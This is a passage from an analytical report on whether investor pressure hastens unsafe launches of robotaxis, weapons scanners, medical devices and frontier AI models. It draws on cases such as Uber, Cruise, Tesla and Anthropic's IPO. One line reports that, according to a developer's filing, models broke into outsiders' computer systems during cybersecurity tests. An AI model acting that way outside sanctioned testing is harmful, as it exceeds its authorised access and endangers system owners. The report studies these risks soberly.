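Recalls may also be too rare for a study to detect a difference. At a recall rate of 2%, a study would need about 1,100 software devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries of all kinds in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and only a small fraction can have come from companies that recently went public.

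It would be more practical to measure the testing itself, since every device has a testing history, whether or not it is later recalled. For each company, researchers could compare devices from before and after listing by how many patients they were tested on and how many months passed between the finished design and the application to the FDA. If listing shortened the tests, that would be direct evidence that the stock market hastens launches. The FDA's public summaries sometimes give the number of patients, but the dates are mostly in the companies' own files.

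## Did investor pressure hasten launches of self-driving cars and weapons scanners?

The best evidence that investors hastened an unsafe launch comes from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, but it is incomplete. An investor had promised Cruise another $1.35 billion once its cars ran without drivers. At Uber, the pressure came mainly from managers' fear that their chief executive would close the self-driving project. Tesla met the launch date it gave investors, but only by launching a smaller service with an employee in each car. Evolv, which sells weapons scanners to schools, seems to have oversold its product rather than rushed it.

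### What would count as evidence

A convincing case that investor pressure hastened a launch would meet three conditions. First, investors had a stake in the launch date, such as a payment due at launch, a share offering planned soon after it, or a promise made on an earnings call. Without such a stake, the hurry may have come from rivals or ambition. Second, managers went ahead after someone warned them that the system wasn't ready. Without a warning, they may have believed it was ready. Third, the system failed in the way the warning described. If it failed in a different way, heeding the warning might not have prevented the failure.

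Even a case with all of these features wouldn't prove that investors caused the launch, because the company might have picked the same date without pressure from them.

Official reports are the best source on what went wrong, but accident investigators rarely ask why a company was in a hurry. Most of what we know about that comes from anonymous former employees, some of whom have reasons to blame their old managers.

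### Uber

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software to leave emergency braking to the human operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager.

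Uber had good reason to expect this kind of failure. From April 2017 to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, although it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. Midway through that period, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made recording events, the second person's job, easy enough for the driver to take over. Business Insider reported that some employees thought the change was unsafe, and that one engineer compared it to drivers "watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time".

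Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager, emailed executives and lawyers that the cars were "routinely in accidents", partly because of the operators' "poor behaviour" (BBC News' *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*). He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" (SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*, 2018). The email came too late to be good evidence that managers overrode a warning. The phone violations are better evidence because Uber had known about them for months.

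The evidence that investors caused the hurry is much weaker. Uber was not publicly traded in March 2018, and news outlets did not report that it had filed to go public until that December. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became chief executive in 2017, had considered closing the self-driving unit because keeping it would cost billions. He kept it and aimed to offer driverless rides by the end of 2018 (Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car By The End*). The unit's leaders planned to take him on a demonstration ride in about April 2018. Business Insider's sources said the leaders feared for their jobs and some employees earned bonuses for hitting milestones quickly.

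In November 2017, Uber's product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself. They said sudden maneuvers could endanger other drivers if the car was reacting to something that wasn't there. Business Insider doesn't establish that the demonstration was the real reason, though the timing looks suspicious.

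The year-end goal was unrealistic. Uber was struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had averaged about 5,600 in California, according to a New York Times report summarized by 12 News. Differences in the roads and in the definitions of an intervention could hardly explain a gap of more than 400 to one. At 25 miles an hour, 13 miles takes about half an hour, which is long enough for an operator to stop paying attention.

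Uber said that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had ended them. It admitted in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Like the customer counts that analysts ask for, counts of miles driven without human help reward a company for using a system more, whether or not it is safe.

Uber was in a hurry and had been warned of the danger that killed Herzberg, but the people its managers wanted to impress were inside the company. Khosrowshahi presumably had investors in mind when weighing the cost of the unit, so their influence was indirect at most. Uber was also rushing a road test rather than a commercial launch, since it had stopped carrying passengers in these cars in November 2017.

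### Cruise

In May 2018, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $900 million in Cruise immediately and another $1.35 billion once its cars were ready for commercial deployment (Fortune (2018)). Cruise expected to reach that point in 2019, according to *Cruise to raise $1.35 billion from SoftBank as it readies robotaxis*. The second payment gave Cruise a clear financial reason to launch, but no launch followed for more than two years.

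Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, left at the end of 2021 after a dispute with Mary Barra, the head of General Motors (GM), over when Cruise should go public. Within two months, under its co-founder Kyle Vogt, Cruise was offering driverless rides to the public in San Francisco, according to Mathews's *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup...* (2024). Vogt announced that Cruise had "officially hit that milestone" for receiving SoftBank's money (Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*). Barra told GM's shareholders that the launch brought Cruise closer to $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade (Fortune (2022)).

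Cruise had 70 robotaxis in San Francisco at the end of 2022 and more than 400 on the road by August 2023. SoftBank's money can't explain this expansion, because GM had agreed in March 2022 to buy SoftBank's stake, according to Fortune (2022). One of Mathews's sources said that Cruise had set an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023 and that Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night".

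The goal probably mattered more as a sign of progress than as a source of cash. Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, so $150 million would have covered about 8% of the loss. Cruise was also central to GM's pitch to investors, and Vogt was "a constant presence in investor calls", according to Fortune (2023). In August 2023, GM's finance chief said that Cruise had "largely solved all the technology challenges" and was aiming for $1 billion in revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters report quoted in *GM reports battery problems but self driving Cruise doing well*.

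Former employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. Some told Mathews that the cars froze in intersections and couldn't see objects close to the ground, and one said, "These vehicles were not ready. And we would say as much." Another said that Cruise had "thoroughly tested" the cars before the 2022 launch and had cut the size of the fleet when small problems appeared. The case that Cruise moved too early is therefore stronger for the 2023 expansion than for the 2022 launch.

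In internal documents obtained by The Intercept, Cruise staff also warned that they couldn't rule out that one of the company's cars, driving by itself, might have struck a child in a simulated test (Futurism). Cruise denied that its cars failed to detect children or take proper care around them.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The crash partly matches the complaint about low objects, but Mathews's sources made that complaint afterward, when they knew which of their worries would seem important. The written warning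 about children concerned a different danger.

It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. One injury is too few to show whether the cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one injury per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, the lawyers blamed "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude for Cruise's failure to tell officials plainly about the dragging. They read more than 205,000 documents to investigate what Cruise had told regulators, but did not examine whether its cars were safe or why it had expanded so fast. The report quotes GM's stated policy of offering self-driving services "as soon as possible" with safety as "the gating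 metric".

Cruise later paid a criminal fine of $500,000 for filing a false report, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and $112,500 to the utilities regulator. It also settled with the injured woman for $8 million to $12 million, Mathews reports. These payments total $10 million to $14 million, or about 0.1% of the more than $10 billion GM had put into Cruise. Losing its California permit hurt Cruise far more, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

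GM's investors also sued. In March 2025, a judge found it plausible that Cruise had misled them by claiming that its cars drove with "the human out of the loop", but not by calling the cars "fully driverless" (Alston & Bird (2025)). In February 2026, the judge dismissed the claims against GM and its executives, who hadn't made the statements still in dispute (Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026)). The lawsuit is about what Cruise told investors, so even if the investors won, that wouldn't show that they had pushed Cruise to hurry.

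Rivalry could explain the expansion just as well. A New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Another look at Cruise* reports that insiders blamed a culture that put speed before safety and said Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo the way Uber had dominated Lyft. Vogt may also have believed that delay would lead to more deaths. A former employee told Mathews that Vogt talked about deaths from drunk driving at almost every company meeting.

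### Tesla

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has promoted self-driving cars for over a decade and has repeatedly predicted that they were about to arrive. Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* explains that customers have paid thousands of dollars for a feature called Full Self-Driving, which requires constant supervision. In September 2024, a federal judge rejected investors' claims that Musk had misled them.

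In January 2025, Musk told investors that Tesla would start a paid driverless service in Austin, Texas, that June. The service started on June 22, but with a small number of cars, invited passengers and a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla's shares rose 8% the next day, while the S&P 500 rose 1%. The rise added roughly $80 billion to Tesla's market value of about $1 trillion. In October 2024, the shares had fallen by about 9% when Musk unveiled a robotaxi prototype but gave few details.

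Those reactions are what one would expect if investors rewarded launches rather than plans, but two days of trading in such a volatile share prove very little. Tesla also met the date it had promised investors partly by launching less than it had promised. It put an employee in every car, which is the sort of precaution a careful outsider would want. A public deadline can therefore lead a company to shrink a launch rather than make it more dangerous, at least while investors are satisfied with the smaller version.

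Tesla's best-known court defeat concerns Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. In April 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, who had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

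In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers stop drivers from using systems like Autopilot on roads they weren't designed for. A driver later had a fatal crash on such a road. But Autopilot had already launched in 2015, and the verdict doesn't show that Tesla chose its launch date or its lack of restrictions to please shareholders.

### Evolv

Evolv was already selling its Express scanner when it went public in 2021, so the stock market can't have hastened the original launch. It could still have encouraged Evolv to sell to schools more aggressively than the scanner's performance justified.

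The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Evolv in November 2024, accusing it of making false or unsupported claims that its Express scanner could detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and outperform metal detectors (Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*). Evolv had called Express a "weapons detection" system rather than a metal detector. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction" in its complaint because the scanner detects only metal.

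ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that Evolv's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a school stabbing. Under the settlement, Evolv had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and it may no longer make unsupported claims about what its scanners detect. Evolv said the case was about its past marketing rather than the value of its scanners.

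Unlike most AI washing, Evolv's claims could put people in danger, because schools relied on them to decide how to search students. But one missed knife doesn't show that the scanners were worse than the alternatives. A metal detector set to catch every knife would also stop students for keys and laptops, and many schools would otherwise have had no scanner at all. Cera and Koppelman report in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that some schools kept their scanners, and that one safety director reported confiscating several firearms on the first day of use.

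The public record of the Evolv case doesn't include a launch date promised to investors or an internal warning that managers overrode. The record is good evidence that a listed company can oversell a safety product, but not that its shareholders made it do so. On the day of the FTC's action, Evolv's shares fell 11% and then recovered to trade slightly higher (*Evolv shares volatile on FTC probe over AI-powered systems* (2024)).

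### Waymo

In 2023, Waymo and Cruise ran driverless taxis on the same streets in San Francisco. Like Cruise, Waymo had taken outside money, including $2.25 billion in 2020, the same amount that SoftBank had promised Cruise. Both companies' cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, but Waymo expanded cautiously while Cruise rushed to reach cities across the country, according to *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025).

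By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Waymo's own researchers estimated that the cars had been in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The estimate is based on far more driving than Cruise ever did. But in December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

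Waymo took billions from outside investors but expanded more slowly than Cruise. Investors may still have contributed to Cruise's haste, because the two companies' investors were in different positions. Alphabet earns so much from advertising that its share price hardly depended on robotaxis, whereas GM was using Cruise to persuade investors that a carmaker deserved the valuation of a technology company. Waymo had also started four years earlier, and its technology may have been better.

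### What the cases leave out

| Company | Were investors tied to the date? | Was there a warning? | Did the failure match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Only indirectly | Yes, about operators using phones | Yes |
| Cruise | Yes for the 2022 launch, less clearly for the 2023 expansion | Yes, but employees disagreed | Partly |
| Tesla, robotaxi | Yes | Not established | Not established |
| Tesla, Autopilot | Not established | Yes, from the NTSB | Yes |
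| Evolv | Not established | Not established | Not established |

No company has a clear "yes" in every column. Cruise comes closest, but the link to investors is strongest for its 2022 launch, and the injury came after its 2023 expansion. Investors may well have contributed to that expansion, along with Vogt's ambition and competition with Waymo.

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, which makes investor pressure look more dangerous than the evidence warrants. Suppose 16 of 20 companies are under pressure from investors, and a quarter of the companies in each group, pressured or not, have a serious failure. Four of the five failures will be at companies under pressure, even though the pressure caused none of them. Nearly every robotaxi company needs to raise billions of dollars, so an investigator who looks for an impatient investor after a crash will usually find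 one.

Warnings are easy to find after a failure. Business Insider reported that Uber's software team leaders heard about hundreds of problems every week. Among that many, at least one is likely to resemble whatever eventually goes wrong. Judging whether managers were reckless would require knowing how many equally serious warnings were not followed by a failure, and how often managers at safer companies ignored similar ones.

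Relying on failures as evidence can also make investors' influence look smaller than it is. A company that launches too early and gets lucky attracts no investigators, so the emails in which its managers discussed the share price stay private.

Delays also get little attention. Cruise went more than two years without the $1.35 billion that a launch would have brought. Knowing why it waited would be as useful for judging investors' power as knowing why it launched in 2022.

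## Do investors shorten safety testing at the leading AI developers?

Nobody has shown publicly that investors made Anthropic, OpenAI or Google shorten safety tests on a new model. There is evidence that these developers are in a hurry, but insiders mostly blame competition between them, which would exist even without shareholders. Investors' influence is likely to grow, because Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and OpenAI plans to do so in 2027.

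### Who pays for the models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026)). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

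OpenAI is privately held. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026)), and has since moved the listing to the first half of 2027. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investor demand was lower than it had expected, and it now seeks at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, is publicly listed and can pay for much of its AI with advertising profits.

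Anthropic could easily afford to delay a model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the IPO filing, puts the company's cash at $131 billion before the offering and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If a 90-day delay cost a tenth of a quarter's revenue, the loss would be $1.7 billion, or just over 1% of that cash. Managers have more reason to worry about the share price, because a fall of only 1% would wipe out $15 billion of market value, nearly as much as a quarter's revenue. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $750 billion on computing, so it will need either very fast growth or more money from investors.

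### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and discloses that four of its models broke into outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It also warns that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

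These warnings reveal little about how carefully Anthropic tests. Investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. Chakravorti complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the filing covers the dangers to shareholders but hardly mentions those to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

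*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. Bankruptcy would therefore limit what a developer paid for such a catastrophe even more than it would for a maker of medical devices. This limit affects the incentive to launch early.

### Testing times and weaker promises

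Developers rarely publish how long they test a model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for one tester of GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both accounts could be true. Software can run tests in an afternoon that once took a team weeks, so the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how careful the testing was. But automated tests find only the dangers that someone has thought to test for. The GPT-4 tester said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

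Anthropic has weakened a promise to pause training. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, the company once said that if a model crossed certain thresholds, it "will pause training until" safeguards were in place. In February 2026 it turned key commitments of this kind into public goals, according to *Longitudinal review*, a page on a website hostile to the company.

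Anthropic's current policy allows it to take its rivals into account. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk other developers' AI already poses. OpenAI adopted a related clause in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

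A developer might reason this way even without shareholders, because stopping alone achieves little if others carry on. But if every developer measures its risk against what the others have released, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

The US government was also putting pressure on Anthropic in February. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, argues that the Pentagon weakened Anthropic's mission before Wall Street could, since the company dropped its binding commitment to pause training within days of a Pentagon ultimatum. The timing is weak evidence for this, because the dispute Nolan describes was about how the government could use Claude, not about pauses in training, and Anthropic refused to give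 way in that dispute. It gave up federal business a few months before filing for an IPO, which suggests that it will sometimes put a principle before revenue even when investors are watching.

### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. In posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that improves itself (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much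 more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building AI.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his stock options would have vested, citing safety and competitive pressure (Kanchwala 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Giving up that money makes him more credible than someone with nothing to lose. However, he objected to what the companies are trying to build, not to managers cutting tests short.

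David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He wrote that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson particularly objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argues that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026). Iterative deployment can reveal faults that appear only in real use, though a small supervised trial would reveal many of them with less damage.

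OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that the company had delayed a model release over safety concerns. News of the delay came while OpenAI was trying to raise billions from reluctant investors, when it had the most reason to appear to be moving fast. The delay shows that investors don't always get the earliest possible launch, though one delay doesn't show that OpenAI waits whenever it should.

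Coxon blamed competition and Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture. Investors may have contributed to both, but neither resignation is evidence that they did.

### Models and methods held back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Only organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic presumably loses some sales because of these restrictions, so it isn't simply selling its most capable product to as many customers as possible.

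But restricting who can use a model is different from testing it for longer. Anthropic released both versions on the same day, ten days before its shares began trading, so investors had a stake in the date, though that alone doesn't show that Anthropic rushed. The restriction may also benefit investors, because a cyberattack carried out with Mythos would hurt the share price.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, they told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. This is real restraint, because publishing the details would have impressed investors and researchers. But the companies gave up fairly little, since they could still announce the discovery and didn't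 have to sacrifice a product. A longer delay to a finished model that customers were waiting for would be stronger evidence that safety can outweigh commercial pressure.

### Share prices around model releases

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) examines share prices after major model releases and seems at first to show that investors reward developers for releasing models. It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 language models. The records cover 380 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from January 2024 to April 2026. Borri and colleagues combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index of AI use. They then estimated how strongly each listed company's shares moved with the index, as β does for the market as a whole, and sorted the companies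 into five groups by this estimate.

In the five days around releases by leading developers, the most exposed group of shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known patterns in returns, such as differences between small and large companies, reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had weaker effects.

Releases probably added about 1.4 percentage points of the 1.7%, because the most exposed shares also beat the least exposed by 0.34% in weeks without a major release.

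More importantly, the study doesn't measure a reward to the developer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares during the period. The exposed companies come from across the economy. Retailers are the most positively exposed, and health companies are among the most negatively exposed. If a new Claude model lifts a retailer's shares, Anthropic's managers gain nothing. The gap could also come from a fall in the shares of companies that AI threatens. Alphabet is both a developer and a listed company, and its shares fell after its Bard chatbot made a public error in 2023, but the study's averages combine it with many other companies and don't separate carefully tested models from hurried ones.

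Researchers can now study how Anthropic's own shares react to its releases, but they will have to wait for enough releases to detect an effect. If the abnormal return has a standard deviation of 4% a day, or about 7% over three days, a study would need about 15 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting an average three-day effect of 5%, and nearly 400 to detect an effect of 1%.

### Can a company's structure resist investors?

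Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business, which is also a public benefit corporation. This legal form protects directors who delay a profitable model but doesn't require them to do so.

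Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it has five trustees, whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in its success. The trust generally elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases could not take control of the board, however many shares it bought.

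These protections limit the power of shareholders' votes but don't remove pressure from the share price. The founders and employees own shares, and Anthropic may need to sell more shares to pay for computing. In models of short-termism, both conditions make managers care about the current price. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so the trustees' independence may matter least when the people with the most to gain agree.

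Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. A tenth of the whole company was worth $150 billion at the offer price, though the required stake is worth somewhat less because some shares don't count toward the threshold.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less. Demand was still strong, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Nobody knows how much investors would have paid for shares in an ordinary company with the same models. They may also have been unconcerned about the structure because they don't expect it to cost them much.

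OpenAI came closest to a real test of legal control in November 2023, under an earlier structure. The nonprofit's board, which had no duty to maximize investors' returns, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid. Investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered him a job, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. Altman was back within five days. The board hadn't accused him of cutting tests short, but the episode showed that legal control gives a board little power if the staff and the money can go elsewhere. Anthropic's trust faced no comparable test in the 16 days between the listing and December 5, 2026.

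### Investors, rivals, governments and the mission

Rivalry between developers could account for most of the hurry that insiders describe. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it can use AI to speed up its own research, according to Mowshowitz, and it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Governments also add pressure, as the Pentagon did when it wanted fewer limits on military use.

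Belief in the mission can also shorten safety testing. Amodei told investors that AI, done right, could bring "an age of miracles". Someone who believes this, and thinks a more careless rival would otherwise build it first, may see each month of delay as a loss to everyone. Kyle Vogt talked about drunk-driving deaths when he was at Cruise, which suggests a similar outlook.

These motives are hard to separate because they reinforce one another. A developer that falls behind its rivals finds it harder to raise money, and without money it can't buy the computing power it needs to catch up.

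Google competes with Anthropic and OpenAI but depends less on new outside money, so comparing their testing times could help separate the effects of fundraising and rivalry. The comparison is only partial because Google's managers also hold shares. If the need to raise money were the main cause of haste, Google should test its models for longer than the other two. If rivalry were the main cause, all three should test for about equally long, and Anthropic's testing times should hardly change now that it is listed. The developers don't routinely publish the dates that would help settle this.

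## Do share prices fall enough after AI failures to deter them?

Share prices often fall when a company's AI fails, and one bad failure can reduce a company's market value by far more than a typical AI announcement raises it. The threat of a fall deters carelessness best when the failure harms customers who can switch to a competitor. It deters much less when the victims aren't customers, when the fault stays hidden for years, or when the managers responsible have already sold their shares.

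### The case for market discipline

An AI developer can lose future sales after a failure. If a hospital chain learns that a diagnostic system misses tumors, it may cancel the contract, warn other hospitals and refuse the developer's next product. If the lost sales would have brought profits worth $150 million today, investors should value the developer at $150 million less, and also subtract whatever they expect it to pay in fines and damages. They can do this within hours and without proof of negligence, while a court may take years.

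A far-sighted investor who knew that a company had skipped its tests would pay less for its shares before any failure happened. Investors also have a motive to look for such carelessness, since the first to learn of it can sell before the price falls. Some specialist funds already seem to check companies' AI claims against their hiring, although staff lists are much easier to find than test results.

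There is some evidence that investors think ahead in this way. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) compared US companies outside the technology sector by their ESG scores, which rate how companies handle environmental, social and governance risks. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the lowest-scoring fifth had an average CAR of −2.9% and the highest-scoring fifth about +1.0%. The link between scores and returns was stronger at companies more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the score, especially data privacy and security. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts didn't differ between the two groups, but options that pay out in a crash became relatively more expensive for low scorers. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors saw a greater risk of AI disasters at these companies and wanted compensation for bearing it.

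For a $10 billion company, a gap of 4 percentage points is worth $400 million, about 20 times the average gain in the chatbot study. But the gap is between the worst- and best-rated companies over a single fortnight, when other news could have favored the same shares. Ceccarelli and Wang found a similar pattern when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman a year later, which makes a coincidence less likely. A bigger problem is that ESG scores don't measure testing, and a company with excellent privacy rules can still launch an untested medical system.

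In 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bought low-scoring companies with high AI exposure and bet against high-scoring ones gained about 55%. This is too large to be only a reward for bearing the extra risk, which is how Ceccarelli and Wang interpret it. If a company's profits are 20 years away on average, a 4% fall in its share price raises a buyer's expected return by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. Most of the gain must have come from something else, possibly including an overreaction in 2022.

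### Event studies of AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the broadest event study of actual failures, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and they fell more at small companies and in more recent years. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. If that order is right, investors care more about a product that gives wrong answers than about one that endangers people, which makes sense if they are estimating how many customers the company will lose. But the four types average only 30 failures each. If three-day cumulative abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, a difference of less than about 1.8 points between two types could easily be chance.

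The largest estimated loss comes from a sample of only five US financial companies, the smallest of any study here. In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found that these companies had an average short-term cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04%, while the industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. One collapsing company can't explain the average, because if the other four had each lost 2%, it would have had to lose about 97%. However, the five had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without AI incidents, so some may already have been in trouble. Their average loss is therefore a poor guide to how far a bank's shares would fall after a typical AI failure.

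Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, studied 31 fines of at least €450,000 that European regulators imposed on listed companies from 2020 to 2022. The fines were for breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so they are only a loose proxy for AI failures. Only three of the 31 companies had a statistically significant fall in share price between five trading days before the fine and five days after. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues conclude that the market doesn't react.

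Their own figures don't support such a firm conclusion. If a share's abnormal return varies by 2% a day, an 11-day fall has to exceed about 13% to be significant for one company, so the test would miss most real reactions. The average of the 31 CARs is −2.1%, with a standard error of about 1.3%, which is compatible with no reaction but also with a fall of more than 4%. One of the three significant falls was Google's in March 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting markets.

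Share prices didn't fall significantly more after larger fines, which Méndez-Suárez and colleagues take as a sign that companies treat a fine as the price of breaking the rules. Meta received four of the fines in about 15 months, totaling €912 million.

### The Bard error

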